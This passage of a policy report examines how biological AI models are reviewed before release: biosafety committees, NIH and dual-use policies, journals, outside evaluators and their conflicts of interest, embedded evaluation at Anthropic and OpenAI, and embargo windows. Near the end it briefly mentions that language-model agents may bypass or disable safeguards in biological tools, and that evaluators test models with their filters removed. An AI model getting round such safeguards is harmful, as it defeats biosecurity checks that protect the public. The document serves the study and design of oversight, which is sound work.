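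Acting early also has a drawback, because less is known about the model. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads* (the first author is the researcher Benjamin Trump, not the president), propose using the "embargo window" between when a developer or evaluator notices a worrying capability and when the model is widely released. They think the June 2026 order helped to establish that governments may act at this stage, but they consider 30 days a poor guide for biology, where assessing a model may take weeks or months.

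The embargo would end when specific work was complete, such as an audit or an update to DNA synthesis screening. Before it began, someone would record what had triggered it, what evidence would permit release, which evaluators would take part and who had the authority to decide. This would make a delay easier to defend than a fixed waiting period, since developers would know what they were waiting for. The embargo could drag on if the evaluators were short of staff, so a deadline would still be useful.

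Trump and colleagues warn that a developer could use a pause to protect its commercial position or to move important decisions out of public view. They also argue that a pause is worthwhile only if people use it to fix something. In their main example, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious software flaws before wider release. Software companies can often repair such flaws quickly, but biology has fewer quick repairs. The relevant experts are also scattered across hospitals, universities and public health laboratories, so a small circle of trusted partners would leave out many of these experts.

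When a university group develops a model, the last chance to intervene may come when someone is about to upload the weights, and the group doesn't have to tell the government beforehand. Requiring a few weeks' notice would give an agency a modest power compared with a veto, but without that notice, even an agency with a veto could first learn of a model from the paper announcing that anyone can download it.

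## Why biosafety committees and journals rarely review models

University biosafety committees and journal editors could in principle check a developer's self-review of a biological AI model, but they seldom do. The committees can stop dangerous experiments, but they oversee physical work with biological material. Although editors can refuse a dangerous paper, they usually see a model only after its developers have released it.

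### What brings a project before a committee

An institutional biosafety committee approves certain laboratory work with genetic material or pathogens at its institution. In the United States, its duties come mainly from the NIH Guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, introduced nearly 50 years ago. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) describes the Guidelines as a term and condition of award. They are not a law, but a university that ignores them puts its grants at risk. An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must apply the Guidelines to all of it, including projects with other funders.

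The committee reviews a project if it involves laboratory work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that someone has spliced together or made artificially. NIH (2024) lists four groups of experiments for which the committee must approve the risk assessment and the containment level. The containment level sets physical precautions such as sealed cabinets and protective clothing. Some of these experiments also need approval from NIH.

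Training a model involves no such molecules. A viral genome in a training set is text in a file and cannot infect anyone. Committee members usually ask how a spill might happen and whom it would expose, and these questions don't apply to a computer program. They worry mostly about accidents, whereas the main worry about a model is that a stranger will deliberately misuse it, perhaps years later and in another country.

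The committee does become involved if researchers make a model's designs in the laboratory. But it reviews only the molecules or organisms they plan to make, and the model could design thousands of others.

The members' expertise fits this job. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. The draft would keep the present minimum of five committee members, at least two of them with no other tie to the institution. Depending on the institution's research, the committee must also include specialists in laboratory safety, animal containment or ecological risk. No member has to understand machine learning, although the committee may call in consultants.

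The committee also depends on researchers to submit their projects. A safety officer who inspects a laboratory's rooms and equipment may notice a project that researchers failed to submit, but no comparable officer checks what each model on a university's computing cluster is for. Hanke and colleagues warn that if academic developers had to flag their own models for review, some might keep quiet to save money or protect future funding.

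Biosafety committees are more open than most model reviewers about the work they do cover. Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish the minutes of committee meetings, and NIH publishes the members' names, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Anyone can look up who approved a routine cloning experiment at a US university, whereas the names of those who told EvolutionaryScale that ESM3-open was safe to release are not public. The draft policy also bars committee members from approving projects in which they take part or have a financial interest.

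### Companies without a committee

The Guidelines usually don't require a start-up with no NIH money to set up a committee. Some biotechnology companies have one anyway, by choice or because a city requires it, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for recombinant DNA work. A company that only trains models has no laboratory for a committee to oversee. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in November 2026, notes that the United States has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity. The only rules that carry legal penalties cover a list of dangerous agents and toxins.

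Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, told a workshop in April 2025 that he and his colleagues had used the company's AI model to design molecules similar to known toxins for a conference demonstration. He had no training in dual-use issues and had not assessed the benefits and risks. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he said, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). People later contacted him hoping to use the technology to cause harm, and he refused. His model designed chemicals, but the owner of a small protein-design company could be in the same position.

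### NIH's plan to modernise biosafety

NIH began revising its rules in September 2025, promising to keep pace with "today's rapidly advancing science and technology" (NIH, 2025). It held six regional listening sessions, published the draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) gave autumn 2026 as the target for a final version, which would take effect six months after publication.

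The draft would extend committees' remit from recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids to nearly all biohazards, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions. But it covers only research "in laboratory settings", which it defines as work inside facilities with a biosafety level, so model training would remain outside it. Its definition of a novel organism can include one that researchers made "in conjunction with" artificial intelligence. If no official containment level existed for such an organism, both NIH and the committee would have to approve the work.

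The draft allows an institution to give its committee extra duties, which "need not be restricted to research within the scope of the Policy". A university could therefore ask its committee to review models without waiting for NIH to change the definition of a biohazard.

### The dual-use policy and its replacement

A separate US government policy on dual-use research came closer to covering models for a short time. *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP*, issued in May 2024, included computer models as voluntary guidance in a chapter on research outside the policy's scope. It recommended that institutions review models "directly enabling" the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel biological agent or toxin, and write a plan to reduce the risks. Because of the word "directly", the developer of a general protein model could argue that the model enabled such a design only indirectly, after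 a user had done a good deal of further work.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. They missed that deadline by more than ten months. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

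The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of several broad ways. If a project might do this, an independent federal body must review it before an agency can fund it. These rules apply when researchers plan to make or modify an agent they designed on a computer. But purely computational research, including developing models and designing new agents, is "not prohibited by this policy" unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern.

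The wording leaves some doubt, because research can be permitted and still need a review. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must check all their life-science research against the policy's definitions, and the policy counts bioinformatics as life science. But those definitions describe research "with a biological agent", so a group that only trains a model can truthfully answer that it has none, and the check ends there. The new policy also has no equivalent of the 2024 recommendation that institutions review certain models, so it is less demanding of model developers than the policy it replaced.

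Under a new policy on high-risk life sciences, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies, but only to monitor developments in AI and biology. The policy gives the group no power to examine a particular model. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstated the group's role by calling it a new oversight body that would review how people use the technology.

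Federal agencies could still address models when they implement the policy. They had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions and have until mid-January 2027 to change their grant terms. In early September, NIH wrote on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that its own requirements were still to come. In its November update, the Congressional Research Service still described purely computational work as exempt from the ban.

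For laboratory research, the new policy addresses several complaints critics make about self-review of models. Each institution that supports potentially dangerous work must set up a review group of at least five people with no conflicts of interest. The federal body must provide its experts' names, confirm that they have no conflicts either, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work was not dangerous. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years because of a false declaration. The list of required expertise ranges from microbiology to law enforcement and cybersecurity but doesn't include AI.

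Officials can reasonably argue for leaving models out because a design can do no harm until someone makes it. The protein designers' 2024 commitments rest on the same argument. At the 2025 workshop, Lynda Stuart, who helped write those commitments, described a model's designs as hypotheses that become a worry only when someone transfers them "into the physical world". The government took a similar approach on 5 November 2026, when it required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

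This approach works best for people who depend on US grants. Anyone can download open weights, including people who buy DNA from a supplier that no US agency has certified. Screening can also miss dangerous sequences. In 2025 Microsoft found that some AI-designed versions of toxic proteins got past suppliers' software, according to Pappas in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* The software has since been patched to reduce the problem, but a model review would give some protection against the next such gap.

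### The British alternative

By contrast, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, explicitly included AI and other computational methods among the kinds of pathogen research that people might misuse in a 2025 statement. According to Hanke and colleagues, UKRI encourages researchers and institutions "to seek independent expert advice and independent oversight" so that the expected benefits significantly outweigh the risks.

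A British model developer therefore can't say as easily as an American one that the subject doesn't concern it. But UKRI relies on self-governance, and the developer still chooses whom to ask and what to do with the answer. UKRI also states that its funding terms ensure that researchers consider misuse. Hanke and colleagues found no further information on how this works, so it is hard to know whether the terms have changed how any model was reviewed.

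### How journals check for dual-use risk

A journal's dual-use check usually begins when an author, editor or referee notices a possible problem. The editor then asks specialists for advice. The publisher Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, lets editors order a separate peer review of the dual-use risk. They can ask the authors to change the paper, and must decline it if the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit. Authors also have to disclose whether their work falls under dual-use regulations, where these exist. No such regulations exist for most biological AI models, so an author can comply without mentioning risk.

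Journals have clearer expectations about openness. At the workshop, Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, explained that publishers typically expect authors to share data and code but consider three main kinds of exception. They often reject commercial secrecy as a reason, accept privacy (for patients' records, for example), and decide biosecurity cases individually. "As journals, we don't really have a good general solution," she said.

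Journals' dual-use policies mostly concern papers, data and code, but a model's weights are often hosted on websites that journals don't control. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* that journals have not meaningfully updated these policies since generative AI took off. The policies still follow official lists of pathogens and experiments, so a new protein design, or a model that produces such designs, may not match any entry.

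Few figures exist on how often editors intervene. After a dispute in 2011 over two studies of modified bird flu, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) set up a committee to examine worrying papers. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the workshop that the society had asked some authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. This could mean that dangerous papers are rare, that changes fix them, or that editors are reluctant to reject good science. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many papers the committee examined.

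Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how much worrying material reaches bioRxiv, a website where biologists post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms such as pathogen names and found 2,361 matches. A language model then scored the 1,000 most recent matches and flagged 232. If the remaining matches were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 1% of all the preprints.

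That estimate is weak evidence about AI models. The keywords came from government lists of agents and techniques, so a paper on a protein model that named no pathogen would have been excluded at the start. The language model scored the same papers three times, and its answers were consistent enough for even tentative conclusions on only eight of 17 criteria. Nobody has checked the flags by hand on a large scale, and Sharma and colleagues stress that a flag does not show intent or a real ability to cause harm.

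### Why the check comes too late

A journal takes months to review a paper, and most developers release their models before the review ends. A preprint on AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria appeared in September 2025, and *Science* published the paper in August 2026. By then, Pappas reports, the model used to design the viruses was open source and other people had adapted it for new tasks. Evo 2 was also public for about a year before its paper appeared in *Nature*. If an editor had found a serious problem in either paper, rejecting it would not have recalled the copies of the model already released.

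Preprint sites check papers much faster and less thoroughly than journals do. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that bioRxiv screens for dangerous material and looks harder at riskier papers, but that it needs more resources and a clearer idea of what to worry about. Removing a paper after it is posted can make things worse. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv, a preprint site used widely in computer science, pointed out that copies survive and that removing a paper draws attention to its contents.

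Many models never reach peer review. A developer can post a model on a website with a short technical report, and a company may have no interest in publishing in a journal. An author who does want to publish can try another journal if the first objects. Imperiale considered the publication stage "way too late in the process" to stop anything, and thought that most people doing such reviews don't really know what the concerns are. ASM had already told the White House in 2023 that someone should flag risky research well before publication.

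The bird flu dispute shows that an early warning may not prevent publication. Before the two papers came out, a US biosecurity advisory board that included Imperiale recommended withholding details of the mutations. A panel convened by the World Health Organization later supported full publication because of its value to public health, and the journals published the details.

### AlphaFold 3 and the pressure to publish code

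Scientists also press editors to be more open. On 8 May 2024 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the model's code. Readers got pseudocode (a simplified outline of the program's steps) and a website that allowed a limited number of predictions a day. *Nature* normally expects authors to share the code that others need to test their claims.

More than a thousand scientists signed an open letter objecting that they couldn't check or build on the work, and that *Nature* had failed to apply its own rules. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had refereed the paper and asked for the code without receiving it. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that editors consider many factors when deciding whether code can stay private, including the implications for biosecurity.

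Google DeepMind promised within days to release the model for academic use. In November 2024 it published the code and offered the weights to academics who applied. This was close to managed access, but it happened because scientists wanted more openness, not because anyone had demanded a safeguard.

It is unclear how much biosecurity influenced *Nature*'s decision. Google DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason for limiting access, and it had a commercial reason to keep the code private, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. Vinson's three exceptions suggest that if editors are sceptical of commercial secrecy but sympathetic to biosecurity, any company that wants to protect its code has an incentive to call it dangerous. An editor can test that claim only by asking for the risk assessment behind it.

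A university group that sincerely worries about its model's risks will still have the least trouble if it releases the model openly. Referees will expect to run the model, other scientists may see restrictions as a breach of good practice, and to restrict access the group has to argue for an exception.

### What the workshop participants wanted

A National Academies workshop brought together 250 people on 3–4 April 2025 to discuss how scientists should share computational biology research. The National Science Foundation, a US government funder, paid for it. The National Academies caution that the published account records individual views, not a consensus.

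Many participants nevertheless wanted somebody to assess risk long before publication. They favoured a tiered system, in which most work stays open and only the riskiest gets a closer look. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that tiers would work well for design tools. He said that a person either has access to such a tool or doesn't, and that once anybody has it, its developer loses control of it.

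They also disagreed about who should do the reviewing. Vinson called journals the last step and wanted earlier checks. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds models, thought funders were less able to judge risks than the researchers who knew the work. Imperiale agreed that researchers were the experts on their own work but thought they often missed its dangers. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad didn't want to put researchers in charge of a tiered system. Each had a sensible reason for giving the main responsibility to someone else, which helps explain why no one has taken it.

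### One model from grant to release

Suppose that in 2027 a university group plans to build a model that predicts how mutations change the behaviour of a family of viruses. The group wants to help vaccine designers prepare for new strains.

The head of the group applies for a federal grant and declares that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. This is true under the policy because the group will not handle a virus, so the declaration will pass if an auditor later checks it. The agency's reviewers score the science and recommend funding.

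The university's biosafety committee receives no application. Someone in its office sees the word "virus" in the list of new grants and emails the research group. The group replies that the work is entirely computational, so the office closes the file.

The group then downloads public sequences and laboratory measurements. The ethics board that protects research volunteers isn't involved, because the data describe viruses, not people. The computing cluster's staff check that the group has enough storage and a secure account, but they have no reason to ask what the model will be able to do.

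Ten months into the project, a collaborator wants to test some predictions by making a few harmless viral proteins. This does go to the biosafety committee, which approves the work at a low containment level. The members review it properly, but it involves only a handful of proteins that can't infect anyone. The application mentions the model in one sentence, as the source of the sequences.

Two months later, the group posts a preprint and uploads the model's weights on the same day. The preprint site's screeners find charts of the model's accuracy and no instructions for making anything dangerous. The website that hosts the weights asks for a licence and a description.

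The paper reaches a journal the following month. One referee asks for a comparison with an older model, and another complains that the code is hard to install. The editor wonders about misuse and consults a virologist, who suggests adding a paragraph on responsible use. The group adds it, and the journal publishes the paper eight months after the weights became public. If the virologist had called the model dangerous, the journal could have refused the paper, but people would have kept downloading the model.

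Nobody in this case broke a rule. The head of the group could have asked for a review at any point but didn't have to, and asking would have meant finding reviewers, persuading them to help and perhaps delaying the release.

### Giving committees and journals a larger role

Biosafety committees have three safeguards that self-reviews lack: they can refuse permission, they include outsiders, and members with a conflict of interest step aside. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Pappas that the challenge is to connect existing governance to the new ability to design biology digitally. Hanke and colleagues suggest NIH's modernisation programme as one route to reviews of federally funded models, with training to help committees assess computational work. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that a group of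 researchers believe other parts of life science would not tolerate releases without a basic safety assessment.

Brase said that Lawrence Livermore was extending its existing dual-use reviews to computational research, which suggests that such reviews are workable. But Livermore is a national security laboratory with unusual resources, and Brase said that even its staff lacked the tools and policies to make review decisions consistently.

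The main objection to having biosafety committees review models is that they would be overloaded. If NIH adopts its draft, they will have to learn to review many more kinds of laboratory work, although the draft lets them delegate low-risk cases to a few members. Universities must set up the new gain-of-function review groups at about the same time, and will probably ask some of the same people to serve. Hanke and colleagues warn that adding models to the duties of existing review boards without more staff could make both kinds of review worse. A laboratory hazard missed by an overloaded committee could cause harm sooner than an unreviewed model would.

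Most biological AI models pose no serious risk, so a narrow rule about which models to review would keep the number of reviews low. But if only a few models a year needed review across the whole country, a typical university's committee might see one every several years and never get any practice. Its members would then be judging an unfamiliar technology with little to compare it to. Universities could share a committee that specialises in models. NIH's draft already allows for committees run by outside organisations, so this would not be a big change.

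GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes that developers require proof of good biosafety practice from anyone who wants managed access to a high-risk model. This would be easier for biosafety staff than judging the model, because they would only have to vouch for laboratories, which they know how to inspect. It would not affect models with open weights, which people can download without applying for access.

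Delay also does harm. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the workshop that scientists know less than they should about the bird flu now circulating in animals, partly because restrictions have made it hard to study. A slow committee could hold back vaccine design in a similar way, and its members would probably never hear about the vaccines they had delayed.

An easier, modest change would be for journals to require every paper on a biological AI model to state whether anyone assessed its risks and, if so, who did and what ties they had to the developer. Experience with an earlier form suggests the questions would need to be specific. Between 2017 and 2019 several journals tried a checklist with a box for dual-use oversight, but according to Sharma and colleagues, authors could write what they liked in it and didn't have to explain how anyone had assessed the risk. A better form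 still wouldn't stop a release, but developers who knew they would have to fill it in might arrange a review earlier.

A review can stop a release only if it happens before the weights go online, and the websites that host weights are well placed to do it. Dryad, which hosts research data, offers a precedent. Its staff check every submission for sensitive material before publishing it, and they direct researchers whose data they turn down to a repository with tighter access controls. A host for model weights could do the same for the few models trained on sensitive viral data, although a developer who disagreed with the decision could upload the files elsewhere.

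## Review by outside evaluators

A developer can give part of its risk review to an outside evaluator, a separate organisation that assesses a model or checks the developer's claims. Companies that make frontier language models now do this fairly often, and some publish the terms. Developers of biological AI models could use the same terms, though some terms would suit a protein model much better than others.

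### Advice, evaluation and audit

People use "third-party review" for three different services. Advisers tell the developer which harms to consider and what to do about them. Evaluators run new tests on the model and report what it can do. Auditors check whether the evidence supports a claim the developer has already made, such as that a model adds little risk. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) similarly distinguishes supplementing a developer's expertise, adding independent methods and confirming the developer's claims.

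| Service | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | What should the developer worry about? | A description of the model and its training data, and time with the team |
| Fresh evaluation | What can the model do? | The model itself, with and without its filters, plus time and computing power |
| Audit of claims | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Unpublished results, internal documents and interviews with staff |

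Three experts gave opinions on Protein Set Transformer as advisers. The researchers who retrained Evo 2 in 2025 carried out a new evaluation, and they did not need permission because the weights were public.

An audit needs the most cooperation from the developer. The non-profit METR, which evaluates frontier models, drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also had access to a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report.

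Developers can blur the line between these services, even unintentionally. OpenAI lists Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, among its independent assessors. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make a model safer, but it gives the public much less reason to believe the developer than an audit would.

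### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's principles

The most developed rules for outside evaluators are in AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, the non-profit laboratory Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which is a network of evaluators. SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has published principles explaining how it applies each part. Because SecureBio specialises in biological risk, its principles come closest to a ready-made contract for a biological AI model.

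SecureBio asks some for-profit developers to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses in every public report whether the developer paid. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, which rules out the most direct form of pressure. But a developer can still choose another evaluator next time, and that can put strong pressure on an evaluator, as it did on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

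SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release, and for a copy without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. It can't insist on better access, but it states publicly when it thinks its access was too limited to judge something. Its article *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, which urges the US government to support such testing, acknowledges that access varies between developers and that companies often set the scope of the tests themselves.

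SecureBio's rules on publication are stronger. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. The developer sees each report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but cannot remove a result for being unflattering. SecureBio also withholds hazardous details on its own initiative. It states whether any redaction, whoever prompted it, materially affects the conclusions.

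AEF-1 is weakest on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone with a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found an example in METR's own disclosures. A member of a METR team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, but the answer to the checklist question was still no.

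AEF-1 forbids a developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI appointed Goodfire as an assessor. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman objects that disclosure would be enough to satisfy AEF-1.

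AEF-1 includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, so a conscientious evaluator would report most of these ties anyway. The forum could fix the gap on past jobs by stating in the question how many months back it applies. An evaluator's hope of being invited back would be harder to address, because no checklist can remove it while the developer decides whom to invite.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

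Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished version of a frontier model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, argues that this is too late because a frontier model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. It also argues that some risks depend on how the company monitors the model as much as on the model itself. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies.

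More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations supported this idea in September 2026 by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have access equal to that of highly privileged employees, a direct line to the company's board, and protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the company.

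Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR staff "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates their independence, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its examiners to leave. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators for Anthropic.

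OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly describes "scoped rules of access".

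| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, no end date announced | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Company's power over the report | Redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, no veto | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
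| Evaluator's right to comment on redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right to comment on redactions is easy to copy and probably more useful than it looks. If a company removes evidence, the evaluator can tell readers how much the removal weakened the conclusions. Apollo has a similar right over conversations with OpenAI staff. It can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

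Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company will see the parts withheld from the public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a subject that AEF-1's employment question doesn't cover.

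### When an evaluator faults the evidence

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how an audit can find weaknesses in a developer's argument, even if the conclusion is right. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which is different from judging the risk to be high. The weaknesses matter most for the next model. Anthropic's claim covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the company would need a new argument for anything more capable. If nobody points out the weak steps, it may well reuse them when the risk has grown.

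METR tries to mark where unpublished evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers know what they have to take on trust. It also updated the review and published both versions, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction is harmless or damaging.

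Anthropic was not obliged to act on the criticism, but METR doesn't seem to have lost its access because of it. Anthropic announced the arrangement for six METR staff five months later, and METR published a further assessment of the company on 5 November. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that developers will drop a critical evaluator, but the evidence covers only one company over a few months. Continued access also doesn't prove that an evaluator is independent, since the November team included the person who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

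The same kind of verdict would suit LV-3C and LV-5B, whose developers reached a plausible conclusion on little evidence. An auditor could point out how little evidence they had without accusing them of releasing a dangerous model.

### What would transfer to biological AI models

An audit checks a developer's claims about risk, but few developers of biological models make such claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature even for frontier models, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Developers of biological models are further behind, so for most of them a fresh evaluation would be more useful than an audit. Advice before training would be more useful still, while they can still leave hazardous data out.

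Money is a more obvious obstacle. METR runs on donations, and in August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. A university group that gives its model away has nothing comparable. But the cost for the whole field could be modest if evaluators looked only at the most worrying models. Suppose that 13 models a year needed an assessment, which is the number of tools that the Global Risk Index rated red, and that each assessment took two specialists a month:

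13 × 2 = 26 person-months a year

That is a little more than two full-time posts, not counting computing and laboratory costs. No single university group has a reason to pay for it, which is a bigger obstacle than the total cost.

SecureBio's tests transfer badly to biological models. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines scores on tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work and writing code to run laboratory machines, and its BioTIER test checks whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. A genome model doesn't give advice and can't refuse requests. An evaluator would have to compare its predictions with laboratory measurements, as EvolutionaryScale did for ESM3-open, and write different tests for models that design sequences. SecureBio also tests models without their filters. The equivalent for a biological model is to retrain a copy on the kind of data that the developer left out.

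Frontier evaluators could contribute more to testing combinations of models. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent experiments suggesting that language-model agents may bypass or disable safeguards built into a biological tool, and it wants evaluators to test the two together. SecureBio and the frontier companies already have the skills to test agents, which a protein-design group probably lacks.

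Laboratory confirmation is slow whoever does it. A language model's answer to an exam question can be marked in seconds, but the Arc Institute had to make and test its 285 viral genomes to learn which ones worked. For a dangerous capability, evaluators have to rely on harmless substitutes and past measurements, which leave more room for judgement than a score on a written test.

Access causes most of the arguments at OpenAI, but it is a much smaller problem in biology. Most biological AI models are small enough to run on an evaluator's own computers. They don't act on their own inside a company, so Apollo's case for placing evaluators there hardly applies. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can test the model and publish the results, even if the developer objects. In biology, expertise and repeatable tests matter more than access. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform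 for sharing AI models, stressed that both matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it is too late to withhold them, so the obvious remedy is to give an outside evaluator the same files a few weeks earlier. A developer who intends to publish the weights gives up very little secrecy by doing this but does lose time, which may matter a good deal to a group racing a rival to publish.

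The review of ESM3-open came fairly close to this arrangement, but the outside experts were advisers, and EvolutionaryScale summarised their views. An outside evaluator following SecureBio's principles would have published its own report. SecureBio's examples of pre-release assessments cover GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are frontier language models.

Frontier companies also have stronger reasons to invite evaluators in, including lawsuits and pressure from the White House. SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and protect developers from some legal liability if they submit a model for testing and fix what the testers find. Liability protection might attract a company like EvolutionaryScale, but it would matter less to a university group that doesn't expect to be sued.

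### A pause before release

Evaluators need time between the end of a model's training and its release. In *EMBO Reports* in July 2026, Trump and colleagues proposed giving them this time through an embargo window that would start when somebody finds a worrying capability.

The trigger would be a specific capability, such as getting past a safeguard or making a sensitive task much easier. Trump and colleagues reject triggers based on a model's brand or family, because restrictions tied to a specific function can be narrower and easier to lift. They also want evaluators to consider what a model could plausibly learn from additional data, which would cover a model like Evo 2, whose main safeguard is a gap in its training data.

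Suppose a university group finds that its new model predicts a worrying trait in one family of viruses better than any public tool. During the window, the group writes down that finding, the evidence that would justify release, the evaluators it will invite and the person who will decide. It gives the model to an independent auditor, a public health laboratory and a company that screens DNA orders, at least one of which is in another country. The screening company finds that its software misses some of the model's designs and updates the software. The group then releases the model, perhaps under managed access, with a public account of what the evaluators tested and what changed.

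Trump and colleagues would accept several other endings, including a validated diagnostic test or a public explanation of the remaining risk, but outsiders must be able to see that the condition has been met. Developers would publish the trigger categories, audit procedures, conflict-of-interest rules and overall results, without hazardous details. The article does not include a draft of the conflict-of-interest rules. AEF-1 could serve as a first version if its question about employment were fixed.

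Trump and colleagues warn that a pause can also serve the developer by protecting its market position, hiding its decisions or limiting its legal liability. A company could let favoured customers use a model for months while its rivals waited, or cite the pause in court as proof of care without having fixed anything. Requiring a written exit condition and a public record makes both harder. An academic group is tempted instead to avoid pausing, because it gains nothing from a pause and a competitor may publish first. It might choose a trigger that its model would never meet, or an exit condition it could satisfy in a week.

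Trump and colleagues recommend trying the idea on defined problems before relying on it. One pilot would test how a model's designs affect DNA screening, and others would look at disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. DNA screening seems the best place to start, because evaluators can measure what the screening software misses before and after it is repaired.

### A shared body for biological developers

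A single university group would struggle to organise any of this, but many groups together might manage it. Frontier companies already compare methods and publish common guidance through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum has called for developers of biological tools to work with frontier companies, governments and researchers on evaluation methods, but it does not propose an equivalent body for those developers in its brief on the tools.

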